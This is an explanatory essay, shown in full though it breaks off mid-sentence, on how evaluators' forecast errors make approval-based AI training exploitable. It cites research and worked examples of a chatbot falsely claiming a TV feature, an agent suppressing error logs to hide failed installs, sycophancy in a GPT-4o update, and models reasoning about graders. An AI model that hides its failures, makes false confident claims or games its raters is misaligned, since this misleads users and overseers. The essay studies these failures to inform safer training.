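# How misjudged consequences make approval-based AI training exploitable

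## Why a rating of an AI's output contains a forecast

Developers train AI assistants partly on approval. An evaluator rates what the system wrote or did, or compares it with an alternative, and training makes well-rated behaviour more common. Approval-based training covers every method that uses approval as the reward, whether a person gives it directly or a model predicts what a person would give. The evaluator usually judges an output before anyone has acted on it, so part of the rating is a guess about what will happen next.

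Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution. He asks a shop's chatbot about three sets, and it tells him that one of them has 8K. He decides to buy that one, and when the shop asks him to rate the chat, he gives it five out of five. When the set arrives and he plugs it in, he finds that it does not have 8K. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a shopping experiment around exchanges like this.

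The shopper's approval, five out of five, rests on his expectation that the television will do what he needs. An output's foresight value is the utility an evaluator expects from it before seeing its results. Its true utility is how good the results turn out to be for the person affected. Here, the advice left the shopper with a television he cannot use as he meant to and the bother of sending it back. The forecast error is foresight value minus true utility, which in this case is large and positive. The shopper rated the advice carefully and honestly, and his rating accurately reflected his mistaken expectation.

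Approval can also differ from foresight value because people give marks for courtesy, speed or a pleasant tone. With shopping advice, though, the rating probably depends mostly on the expected purchase. The customer can also underestimate an answer's value. Suppose the chatbot had correctly told him that none of the three sets has 8K. He leaves with nothing, feels that the chat was a waste of time and gives it two out of five, although the answer saved him from a bad purchase. An evaluator who compared the two chats at the moment they ended would prefer the one with the false answer.

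Liang and colleagues give these ideas an exact form. They define utility as the sum of the rewards a person collects over the period after the conversation, with later rewards counting for somewhat less. Foresight value is the expectation of that sum under the evaluator's own beliefs when the conversation ends. In a simplified notation:

foresight value = Σ b(s) × EU(s)

Here s ranges over the possible states of the world, b(s) is the probability the evaluator assigns to state s after the conversation, and EU(s) is the expected utility in that state. Two states matter for the shopper, one where the television has 8K and one where it doesn't. The chatbot's answer changes b but not the television. The problem arises because the shopper is rating the answer while also relying on it as his main evidence of its value.

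### From ratings to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard form of approval-based training. It starts with a language model that has already learned to predict text and imitate good example answers. Three steps follow, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains for statisticians.

In the first step, evaluators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, because comparing answers is much easier than writing an ideal one. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset with feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries on the answers of 21 language models. Someone asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another answers that it was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update and advises checking a recent source. The evaluator prefers the second answer.

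The second step is to fit a reward model, a model that learns from such judgements to predict the approval an output would get. Developers often build it from a language model by replacing the final layer with one that produces a single number, the score r. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, ties the scores of two answers A and B to the evaluator's choice:

P(evaluator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

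When two answers have equal scores, the evaluator is equally likely to pick either. If A leads by one point, the evaluator picks it about 73 per cent of the time, and if it leads by two points, about 88 per cent. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Only the gaps between scores affect the predictions, so adding ten points to every score would leave them unchanged. The data therefore show which answer the evaluator preferred, but not whether either answer helped anyone.

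In the third step, the AI writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm shifts the AI towards answers with higher scores. The algorithm also penalizes the AI more the further it drifts from the model it started as, because a reward model is least reliable on answers unlike those it learned from, and an AI that drifts far can end up exploiting the reward model's weaknesses. Some methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and train the AI directly on the recorded choices, but the training signal still comes from the evaluator's judgement.

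None of the three steps uses outcomes, and the shopper is disappointed only after the first step has ended. The reward model may mispredict the evaluator, and the evaluator may mispredict the results. These mistakes are easy to confuse, but more comparisons tend to reduce only the reward model's. A reward model that predicted our shopper perfectly would still score the false 8K claim at five out of five.

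Few developers now rely on human ratings alone. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model replaces the human evaluator and picks the better answer, at far lower cost. Constitutional AI, an influential version of this method, adds written principles. The model criticises and revises its own answers using these principles, and an AI evaluator then chooses between pairs of new answers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that both methods change who supplies the labels but not the training objective. In a third approach, a program scores the output by comparing a mathematical answer with a known solution or by running code.

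Companies combine human and AI feedback. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 lists reinforcement learning from both. Anthropic also has Claude use a written constitution to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses. The later *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 still mentions crowd workers who help through "preference selection". Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) judge in *Who's in Charge?* that human feedback remains central to this stage of training, and add that most preference datasets capture short-term preferences.

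The newer signals remove only part of the forecast. An AI evaluator that reads only the shopper's chat lacks the same fact he did. The people who write principles still make a forecast, but they make it earlier and more generally, when they decide which kinds of answer tend to serve users well. Automatic checks do better because they test correctness instead of guessing at it, but only for the property they test. Liu and colleagues note that such rewards usually capture a narrow notion of quality and apply only where someone can verify the output objectively. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) observes that even in mathematics and coding, being able to check an answer does not settle what to reward or by how much.

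For open-ended tasks, developers have turned to rubrics, which break quality into explicit criteria. An AI judge assesses each criterion, and the results are combined into one score. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds rubrics most compelling where a task calls for partial credit, good explanation, safety or sound teaching, which no outside test can decide. A rubric makes the judge's reasoning easier to inspect, but if a criterion is "the advice will help the user", the judge still has to guess whether it will.

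### What the evaluator can see, and who the evaluator is

Evaluators can judge some outputs by examining them alone. For example, they can hear whether two lines rhyme or check a sum by hand. They may make mistakes, but everything they need for a correct judgement is available at the time of rating.

The value of other outputs depends on their consequences. Liang and colleagues argue that in many settings, helpfulness is not an intrinsic property of a text but depends on what happens after a person acts on it. Advice is the obvious example. With code, an evaluator can run the tests today but must predict whether a colleague will be able to change the program next year without breaking it. The results of a research plan may be months away, and even then the team learns only how the chosen plan went, not how the rejected one would have gone. An AI agent, a system that acts on a computer instead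 of only answering, can also cause harm that the evaluator doesn't see. If it deletes a folder to free disk space, the evaluator may approve because the log looks tidy, and the loss is discovered only when somebody else needs the files.

A rating contains a forecast if the evaluator could later learn something that would change it. This can be true for only some outputs within a task, or only some qualities of a single output. For example, an evaluator can check the rhymes in a poem for a friend's wedding by reading it, but has to predict how the guests will receive it at the dinner.

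It also matters who rates the output, and sometimes that is the user. ChatGPT, for example, lets people give an answer a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company added those ratings as a reward signal in an April 2025 update. Users know their own needs better than anyone, and they will live with the results. But they tend to rate an answer while the conversation is fresh, and few will return a week later to correct the rating. OpenAI said the signal was often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. That seems fair, but a thumbs-up may be less informative, because users have often already seen the fault they complain about, whereas a thumbs-up for advice mostly reflects their hope that it will work.

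In other cases a third party gives the rating, such as a paid crowd worker or a model standing in for one. A third party may have more time, clear instructions and perhaps access to the product page, which would have exposed the false 8K claim at once. But a crowd worker does not know whether this shopper really cares about resolution or would have been happier with a cheaper set, and must also predict what the shopper will do with the advice before predicting how it will turn out. The worker doesn't normally find out how the purchase turned out either, and so has little chance to learn from bad forecasts. Liang and colleagues treat both kinds of evaluator as forming their beliefs partly from the interaction, which means the AI's output can influence those beliefs.

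### Wrong forecasts and misleading outputs, without a deceiver

An evaluator can be wrong without being deceived. Suppose the chatbot had told the truth and the set did have 8K, but the shopper then found that almost nothing he watches comes in that resolution. His forecast would still have been wrong. Liang and colleagues list several reasons why human evaluators make mistakes: too little time, missing information, lack of expertise and cognitive bias. Bad luck is another, since a sound set can break down in its first month.

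Training can favour misleading outputs even when the AI has no intention to deceive. Imagine that during training the chatbot answers the 8K question thousands of times, with slight variations, about sets whose listing doesn't specify the resolution. Most of the answers say that it isn't specified, but a few, by chance, say "yes". Evaluators who cannot see the listing prefer the confident answers and rate them higher. As OpenAI describes in general terms, training then updates the model so that higher-rated responses become more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. After many rounds the confident "yes" is common. The AI doesn't need to plan this or represent the shopper as someone to fool, but the process does require evaluators who cannot check the claim when they rate it. If they had seen the listing, the same procedure would have removed the false answers.

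The argument about forecasts does not depend on a model having intent or reasoning about its graders, and it would apply to a much simpler system. Models may still take their graders into account. Anthropic reported a tendency in Claude Opus 4.8 to reason about how its outputs would be graded, with apparently modest effects on behaviour, and called it a trend worth watching.

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops tracking its goal once people make the measure itself the target. So approval may be a decent guide to usefulness but become a worse one when people start training an AI to obtain it.

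Reward hacking means earning high reward through behaviour that the designers would reject if they understood it. Liu and colleagues mention repetitive, wordy or stylistically exaggerated answers, which can get high scores from a reward model even though people judge them poor. A false claim about a television differs because it also pleases the person giving the rating, so asking that person again on the same day would not expose the problem.

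Sycophancy is telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. After an April 2025 update to GPT‑4o, OpenAI found that the model had begun validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. It withdrew the update within days. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first public explanation, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

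## How a forecast error becomes an incentive

A shopper who overrates one answer ends up with the wrong television. When evaluators repeatedly err in the same direction, they give one kind of answer more approval than its results deserve, which gives the AI an incentive to produce it. Simple arithmetic shows how large the error has to be, and why some errors only waste effort while others make training harmful.

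### How an answer changes the forecast

In the formula for foresight value, the evaluator's beliefs b depend on what the AI has just written. With y for the AI's output, the formula becomes:

foresight value of y = Σ b(s | y) × EU(s, y)

The output affects this sum in two ways. It affects EU because the shopper acts on the advice when deciding whether to buy a set, which is how advice is supposed to help. It also affects b, and with it the shopper's estimate of how the purchase will turn out. Liang and colleagues argue that in a sound training signal, the shopper's state of mind would count only through what he goes on to do, and would not affect the prediction of how a given purchase turns out.

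A truthful answer also changes b, and improves the forecast. But the sum rises whenever b shifts towards pleasant states, even if the facts don't justify the shift.

In the shopping experiment, a customer's true utility is 0 if he buys nothing and −1 if he buys a product without the feature he needs. If the product has the feature, his utility is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price he paid, so the best possible purchase scores 1.

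On this scale, the truthful reply that none of the three televisions has 8K is worth 0 to the shopper, and the false reply is worth −1. But if he gives the false claim a 90 per cent chance of being true, and thinks the price is the best on offer, he expects 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, so his forecast error is 0.8 − (−1) = 1.8. He would expect to benefit from the purchase at any probability above 50 per cent, so the chatbot doesn't need to convince him completely.

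### What people judge when they compare

All this assumes that people look ahead when a researcher asks which of two outputs they prefer, but much of the work on RLHF has assumed that they don't. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, call the usual assumption "partial return". Under this assumption, people tend to prefer the clip of behaviour with the larger total reward and ignore anything that would happen after it ends.

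Two clips of a car near a brick wall illustrate the problem. In the first, the car is speeding towards the wall but has not hit it yet. In the second, it avoids a crash but gets scraped. Someone judging by partial return would prefer the first clip, because the scrape counts against the second, while the coming crash happens after the first ends. Partial return can also favour buying a lottery ticket if the clip happens to show a win.

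Knox and colleagues propose that people judge by regret, which measures how far behaviour falls short of the best available. Where actions have predictable effects:

regret = V*(start) − [rewards in the clip + V*(end)]

V*(start) is the total reward obtainable from the starting position with perfect decisions, and V*(end) is the same total from the position where the clip stops. The car heading for the wall has a very low V*(end), so its regret is high.

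To compare the two accounts, the researchers recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and taught them the rules of a game in which a delivery van crosses a grid of streets. The participants then compared short clips of the van. After removing people who seemed not to understand the game, the researchers had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. Regret predicted the choices better than partial return did, with an average loss of 0.57 against 0.62. Blind guessing scores 0.69.

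That modest gain amounts to raising the typical probability assigned to people's actual choices from 54 to 57 per cent. But even among pairs of clips with the same difference in immediate reward, people tended to favour the van whose position had improved more. So people do look ahead, at least in a simple game whose rules they have just learned.

The regret formula uses the true V*, which assumes that people have perfect foresight. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is less realistic where people have less expertise. Replacing V* with the evaluator's own estimate introduces the forecast error into the formula. When two clips start from the same position, any mistake about the start cancels, so only mistakes about the end positions can distort the comparison. In chatbot training, the clip is usually a single answer, so for something like shopping advice, nearly all the value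 comes after the clip ends.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) points out that many projects collect human preferences and interpret them as reflecting partial return. If people judge by regret instead, the number these projects treat as reward already includes their expectations about the future.

V* also assumes that the AI will act perfectly from then on. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) replaces this assumption with the evaluator's beliefs about what the AI can do. For example, a coding agent might be able to fix a bug with a small patch or start rewriting the whole module. An evaluator who expects expert work may prefer the rewrite, which might be the right choice for an expert, but an agent that can't finish it will leave the program broken. The paper warns that mismatches between an agent's believed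 and actual abilities can lead to catastrophic outcomes. Its human study found that changing people's beliefs about an agent's abilities changed their preferences.

### When the worse answer wins

Write V(x) for the true utility of an output x and e(x) for the error in its approval, so that approval equals V(x) + e(x). If evaluators rate only on expected results, e is the forecast error. Suppose that a is better than b. The evaluator still picks b when V(b) + e(b) is larger than V(a) + e(a), which rearranges to:

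e(b) − e(a) > V(a) − V(b)

An evaluator will prefer the worse of two answers only when the errors in its forecasts differ by more than the answers differ in value. An evaluator who overestimates every answer by two points still ranks them correctly, because the errors cancel. Underestimating the better answer can reverse the ranking just as overestimating the worse one can. If two answers are almost equally useful, a tiny error can reverse the choice, but little value is then lost.

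In the television case, the error is 1.8 for the false reply and 0 for the truthful one. The truthful reply is better by only 1, so the condition holds comfortably.

Real evaluators are less consistent than this. Liang and colleagues assume a logistic choice rule, the same shape of curve that reward models use, in which a sharpness parameter multiplies the gap in expected utility. At a sharpness of 0 the evaluator chooses at random, and at a very high sharpness he nearly always picks the option with the higher expected utility. With a sharpness of 2, before the outcome is known, the false reply's expected utility is 0.8 higher than the alternative's, so the evaluator picks it in 1 / (1 + e^(−1.6)), or about 83 per cent, of comparisons. Once the buyer has plugged in the set, the false reply's expected utility is 1 lower, and he picks it in about 12 per cent. Liang and colleagues prove that,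 under this rule, choices come closer to the ideal as evaluators see more of the aftermath.

A reward model fitted to the early judgements will score the false reply 1.6 points above the truthful one, whereas one fitted to the late judgements would score it 2 points below.

What the AI then learns depends on how strongly the training algorithm penalizes drift from the starting model. In the standard objective, the best possible policy multiplies the starting odds of one answer against another by e^(score gap / penalty strength). Suppose the chatbot has only these two replies and begins by giving the false one 5 per cent of the time. Training to the optimum would produce these shares of false replies:

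| Penalty strength | Ratings before the outcome | Ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 56% | 0.1% |
| 0.2 | 99% | under 0.001% |

The evaluators' error is the same size in all three rows of the middle column. But as the penalty weakens, optimisation pressure rises, and the same error makes a falsehood the chatbot's normal answer instead of an occasional one.

### Random errors waste effort

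Many errors are unrelated to what the AI wrote, such as when evaluators get tired, misread a sentence or press the wrong button. Suppose V and e are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The AI drafts 100 answers, and the developer keeps the one with the highest approval.

The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.5. Approval is the sum of two such quantities, utility and forecast error, so its standard deviation is about 1.4 times as large and the winner's expected approval is about 3.5. On average, half of that is utility and half is error, so the winner's expected utility is about 1.8.

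This is disappointing for anyone who expected 3.5, but choosing by approval still helped a great deal, because a draft picked at random would have had an expected utility of 0. Searching more drafts helps further, and the best of 1,000 has an expected utility of about 2.3. Larger errors shrink the benefit without reversing it. If the errors were three times as large, the best of 100 drafts would still have an expected utility of about 0.8.

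Developers can also average several ratings. The expected utility of the highest-rated of 100 drafts rises from 1.8 with one evaluator to about 2.4 with nine independent ones. But this only works if the evaluators make unrelated mistakes. Nine shoppers who read the same false claim about a television will all overrate the answer, and their average rating will be about as wrong as any single rating.

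### Errors that make training harmful

The reassuring result depends on V and e being independent, and an AI that can influence beliefs breaks this assumption. A chatbot gains little by exaggerating the merits of a set that suits the buyer, since an accurate description would satisfy him, but it gains much more when the set doesn't suit him. As a result, the worst answers can have the largest errors.

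Now suppose the errors vary twice as much as utility and have a correlation of −0.8 with it. The average error then rises by 1.6 points for each point that utility falls. The draft with the highest approval out of 100 has an expected approval of about 3.4, almost the same as before. Its expected utility is about −1.1, so the user would have done better with a draft picked at random. In this model, the selected draft's expected utility becomes negative once the average error rises by more than one point for each point of lost utility. This is the condition for a wrong choice, applied to a whole population of answers.

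An evaluator can misjudge an action's consequences when information is hidden, such as a product listing that the shopper can't see, or when the consequences are delayed. When a coding agent skips the tests, the evaluator sees the time saved and rates the work before anyone finds the bugs. If training adds up rewards over several steps, an agent can also gain from an early action that leads the evaluator to rate a later one more highly.

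When evaluators make rare but very large errors, choosing from more drafts can make the result worse, even if the evaluators don't change. Suppose they judge 99 drafts in 100 perfectly and overrate the remaining one by ten points, whatever its quality. The top-rated draft then has an expected utility of about 1.4 when there are ten drafts, but only about 1.1 when there are 100. A batch of 100 has a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one overrated draft, which will win even if its quality is only average.

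A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values are fairly common. If independent errors have heavy enough tails and utility does not, the winner's expected utility falls back towards 0, the same as a random draft's, as the search intensifies. It can fall below that only if overrated answers also tend to be bad, as when a false claim sells an unsuitable television.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

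*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalizes hidden information with a model in which an AI agent acts over several steps and the evaluator sees only a trace of its work, such as a log file. The evaluator forms a belief about what happened and judges the run by its expected utility under that belief. The mathematics is the same as for foresight value, except that the evaluator guesses about an unseen past instead of the future. The training algorithm treats the ratings as if the evaluator had seen everything. Given unlimited comparisons, it learns how good each run looks to the evaluator and trains the agent to produce runs that look good.

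Lang and colleagues split the evaluator's error into two parts. Overestimation is the amount by which a run looks better than it was, and underestimation is the amount by which it looks worse. Neither can be negative. Averaged over everything an agent does:

apparent utility − true utility = overestimation − underestimation

Unless the two goals happen to coincide, the agent that training selects has higher apparent utility and lower true utility than the agent that would truly be best. The gap between apparent and true utility is therefore larger for the selected agent. Since that gap equals overestimation minus underestimation, the selected agent must have more overestimation, less underestimation, or both.

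If overestimation has risen, Lang and colleagues call the failure deceptive inflation, meaning that the agent improves its appearance by making evaluators overrate it more. If underestimation has fallen, they call it overjustification, meaning that the agent gives up real value so that evaluators stop underrating it. They prove that the selected agent must show at least one of these failures if the same events always leave the same trace and training finds the optimum. The theorem does not establish how large either failure will be, and "deceptive" here does not imply that the agent intends to deceive.

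In the paper's main example, an agent has to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on its graphics chips, but the CUDA installation may fail. The agent can use the normal command, which logs any error, or add a short instruction that discards error messages. After a hidden failure, the log shows only the driver installation, as if the agent had stopped there. An open failure scores 5 points lower than not trying, and a hidden one scores 5 + r points lower, where r reflects how much the user minds the concealment.

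Let p be the evaluator's suspicion, meaning the probability he gives to a hidden failure when he sees a log that doesn't mention CUDA. An open failure looks like −5 to him, while a hidden failure looks like −p × (5 + r). Successes look the same with either command. Hiding errors therefore earns more approval when:

p < 5 / (5 + r)

If r is 1, the agent gains from hiding errors unless the evaluator's suspicion is above 83 per cent. If r is 5, the threshold is 50 per cent. When Lang and colleagues simulated the example, the agent's behaviour switched exactly where the formula predicts.

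The evaluator's suspicion can be accurate at the start and become wrong because of the training. Suppose that before training, one silent log in ten conceals a failure, and the evaluator knows this. Training on his ratings still favours hiding failures. Afterwards the agent always attempts the installation and always discards the errors, so every silent log conceals a failure, but the ratings already collected were based on a chance of one in ten. Lang and colleagues show that the gap between apparent and true utility would disappear if the evaluator knew precisely how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly from that knowledge, a case they call unrealistic.

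More suspicion does not always solve the problem. Suppose CUDA would install successfully only one time in ten, so the agent should stop after installing the driver. With r at 1, an evaluator whose suspicion is 90 per cent values the resulting silent log at −5.4, slightly below the −5 it assigns to an attempt that fails openly. Stopping looks too much like a cover-up, so training selects an agent that attempts the CUDA installation with full logging, a behaviour called overjustification.

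Correcting for the evaluator's beliefs can fail even if developers know those beliefs exactly. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent discarded error messages, so developers cannot tell from the ratings how much the user values each case separately. Lang and colleagues tested an algorithm that accounts for the evaluator's beliefs on four small cases where ordinary training had failed. It found the best behaviour in three, but they attributed one of those successes to luck.

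### Does every limited evaluation invite reward hacking?

In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) make the much broader claim that any AI optimised under a finite evaluation will neglect whatever the evaluation leaves out, regardless of the training method. They adapt a 1991 model by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in which workers shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to ones that are easy to measure.

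In the AI version, an output has N qualities, such as accuracy, clarity and safety, and the evaluation covers K of them, fewer than N. The AI has a limited amount of effort to divide, and extra effort on any one quality brings diminishing returns. Its behaviour responds partly to the evaluation and partly to what the developer really wants, which it has absorbed to some degree. The evaluation's share of this influence is λ, a number between 0 and 1. If a quality has weight w for the developer and weight r in the evaluation, the AI acts as if its weight were:

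- λr + (1 − λ)w, if the evaluation covers the quality
- (1 − λ)w, if it doesn't

The AI puts too much effort into covered qualities and too little into uncovered ones, which makes the overall result worse than it could have been. In an example with two equally important qualities, only one is covered, w and r are both 1, λ is 0.5, and quality grows with the square root of effort. An equal split of effort would be best, but the AI puts 80 per cent into the covered quality, and total utility falls by about 5 per cent. If λ is 0.9, the covered quality takes 99 per cent of the effort and the loss is about 23 per cent.

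Wang and Huang write that no alignment researcher should find their axioms deniable. Their conclusion follows from the weights above, but the axioms don't imply those weights. The axiom on finite evaluation requires only that the evaluation have fewer dimensions than quality does. A single overall score has one dimension, so K is 1, while N could be 1,000. If that score adds up all the qualities using the developer's own weights, raising it is exactly the same as raising true utility, and no quality is neglected. The model rules this out by assuming that the evaluation covers only some qualities and gives the rest a reward weight of zero.

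They anticipate the objection that one evaluator could judge everything at once. They reply that a single score lets the AI optimise in only one direction, leaving all the others uncontrolled. But one direction is enough if the score makes the same trade-offs as true utility. A score based on forecasts often won't, for the same reasons that apply to the shopper, but that depends on how well evaluators judge, not on the number of dimensions.

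The paper's other main result concerns agents that use tools. Each new tool can interact with every existing one, so the number of things that could go well or badly grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. Evaluation budgets probably grow more slowly, so the share of them that evaluators cover shrinks towards zero. This part of the argument is plausible and a good reason to expect more hidden effects from agents than from chatbots.

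Wang and Huang also conclude that the distortion keeps growing as coverage shrinks, but their proof has a gap. It relies on their earlier result, which shows that partial coverage causes some loss but not that less coverage causes more. In a version of the example above with many equally important qualities and λ at 0.5, the loss is about 5.7 per cent when the evaluation covers a third of them, but only about 0.5 per cent when it covers one in a hundred. The loss falls because the AI puts extra effort into so few qualities, and the goals it has absorbed from the developer guide almost all the rest. If λ were 1, so that only the evaluation mattered, the loss would keep growing as coverage shrank. How much an AI has absorbed of what its developers want therefore matters at least as much as the share of qualities they can check.

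Wang and Huang report no experiments, but they propose a useful one, which is to give the same model larger and larger sets of tools and measure the qualities that its evaluation doesn't cover. They also conjecture that above some level of capability, an AI will start to degrade the evaluation by producing work that is harder to assess, though they offer only a partial argument for such a threshold. The television example suggests that the damage can begin well below it, since one short false sentence is enough to make the shopper misjudge the answer containing it.

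## How well people foresee the results of AI work

The calculations above used invented forecast errors. To measure real ones, researchers have to record what people expect from an AI's work and then wait for the result, which is slow and expensive. The few who have done it looked at research proposals, agents' plans, the speed of skilled programmers, and schoolwork.

### Research ideas before and after the experiments

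A reviewer who scores a research proposal has to guess how its experiments will turn out. In an earlier study, specialists in natural language processing scored proposals without knowing who had written them, and rated the AI-written ones higher than those written by human experts. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested whether the AI-written proposals still scored higher after the experiments were run.

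Forty-three researchers each carried out one proposal. An AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24 of the proposals, and human experts had written the other 19. The researchers named their preferred topics and were assigned proposals at random. They could change details such as the datasets, but not the proposed method. They spent an average of 103 hours each, and each wrote a short paper. Then 58 specialists reviewed the papers and the code, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

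| Average score out of ten | AI ideas before | AI ideas after | Human ideas before | Human ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas lost 1.05 points on novelty, 1.76 on excitement, 1.88 on effectiveness and 1.98 overall. The human ideas lost 0.63 points overall, and their other scores hardly changed. The AI ideas lost significantly more on all four scores, which is the study's firmest result.

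After the experiments, the human ideas scored higher on every measure, but that reversal may be due to chance. None of the differences is significant when each idea counts once. All but the novelty difference are significant when each of the 181 reviews counts separately, but four or five reviews of the same paper are not independent evidence about whether people or AI systems have better ideas.

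If the later effectiveness score is taken as an idea's true value, the experts overrated the AI ideas by 1.83 points more than the human ones. The human ideas were better by only 0.66 points, so the error was large enough to reverse the ranking, and training an AI on the early scores would have rewarded the worse kind of idea. If the 0.66-point difference is due to chance and both kinds are equally good, the early scores would still have favoured the AI ideas for no good reason.

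The fall in scores probably doesn't come from the tendency of high scores to be followed by more ordinary ones, because Si and colleagues did not pick the ideas for their high early scores. There is also little sign that the researchers did a worse job on the AI ideas. Reviewers found the papers from AI and human ideas about equally faithful to the original proposals, and the code equally good. But the researchers spent less time on the AI ideas, 94 hours on average against 113 for the human ones, which may have lowered the AI ideas' later scores.

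The reviewers' comments suggest a simpler reason. Many who read only the proposals assumed that the method would work. One called a proposal worthy of any conference, "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough". Once there were results, almost all the reviewers discussed them. They also noticed missing comparisons and high computing requirements, which hardly anyone had raised at the proposal stage.

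Some of the AI proposals also called for more work than anyone could do in three months. One planned to recruit native speakers and cultural experts to judge a model's answers, which an early reviewer thought could be a major contribution. The researcher who carried it out used a language model as the judge instead, and a later reviewer criticized this choice. In all, researchers dropped a planned human evaluation in this way for six AI ideas and no human ones. Excluding these six does not change the main result.

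The early scores were also a poor guide to individual ideas. The correlation between expected and observed effectiveness was 0.17 for AI ideas and 0.02 for human ones, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. With a correlation of 0.17, the top-rated of 100 drafts in the earlier example would have been only about 0.4 standard deviations better than average, instead of 1.8. But 24 ideas are too few to estimate the correlation precisely, and it could be as high as 0.5.

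The later scores are also opinions, though better informed, and they don't show which papers will be useful to other researchers. All the ideas were about prompting language models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model. A newer model might propose ideas that work better in practice, or ideas that only look better as proposals.

*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) reports a smaller comparison of 26 pairs, each containing a research idea as its authors carried it out and a rewrite of that idea. A judge given only the final texts rated the rewrite higher in ten pairs, and letting the judge look up other documents did not prevent this. Nobody had tested the rewrites, so some of those ten choices may have been right.

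### Agents' plans and finished code

Anyone who approves an AI agent's plan is also predicting its outcome. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people who worked with an agent on six everyday tasks in a simulation. The agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-3.5, wrote a step-by-step plan for each task. Participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome before the agent carried it out.

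In one version of the experiment, 63 people could neither edit the plan nor intervene later, which makes their trust easy to compare with the result. The trust figures below are based on how often He et al. found that trust matched the quality of the plan.

| Task | Plan | Trusted the plan | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanging currency | flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Paying a credit card bill | flawed | 79% | 78% |
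| Booking a television repair | flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Setting an alarm | correct | 94% | 95% |
| Booking flights | correct | 87% | 98% |
| Planning a trip to Japan | correct | 81% | 6% |

On average, 87 per cent of participants trusted the plan, but only 54 per cent of the results were correct. Success ranged from 0 to 98 per cent across tasks, while trust stayed between 79 and 94 per cent. Participants were mostly right to trust the plans for the alarm and the flights, but they trusted the other plans about as much.

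He et al. count trust in any flawed plan as misplaced. That seems too harsh for the credit card plan, because the agent usually paid the bill correctly despite the flaw, as most people had expected. The currency plan was much worse because it put a purchase and a sale in the same step, although the agent could perform only one action per step. The tutorial had explained this rule, so a careful reader could have foreseen the failure.

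The plan for Japan had no flaw for even the most careful evaluator to find. The agent usually went wrong afterwards, by choosing an itinerary that didn't match the request. An evaluator could have foreseen this only by knowing how the agent tended to act.

Even after watching the agent carry out the currency task, about half of these participants still trusted the outcome, which was wrong every time. In other versions of the experiment, letting people edit the plans did not make their trust more accurate. On average, their edits improved the currency plan slightly and made the three correct plans slightly worse. A current agent would probably fail at these tasks less often than GPT-3.5 did, but people who trust nearly every plan would still miss its remaining failures.

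Programmers have similar trouble with finished code. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with at least basic Python programming skills to complete six small tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code had a fault that the automatic checks missed. The researchers had warned participants in the instructions that code could pass the checks and still be wrong.

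The participants failed to fix 43 of 71 such faults. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was almost as high when they missed a fault as when they fixed one. However, they readily noticed that something was wrong when the checks failed visibly. Missing a hidden fault is a mistake about the code as it already is, but someone who confidently approves faulty code will also be wrong about how it will perform.

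A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults in tasks immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure is tentative because it comes from just six people. Halfway through, all participants saw how their first three solutions had done. They then fixed 18 of 35 hidden faults, up from 10 of 36, while their confidence hardly changed. Practice may account for some of the gain.

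Better tools can raise confidence without improving judgement. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes a new interface for checking the work of agents that operate a computer. Users found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their judgements were not meaningfully more accurate.

### Judging AI help after using it

People can misjudge how much AI has helped them even after the work is finished. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a randomised trial for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They recruited 16 developers, who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or barred AI tools for each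 task.

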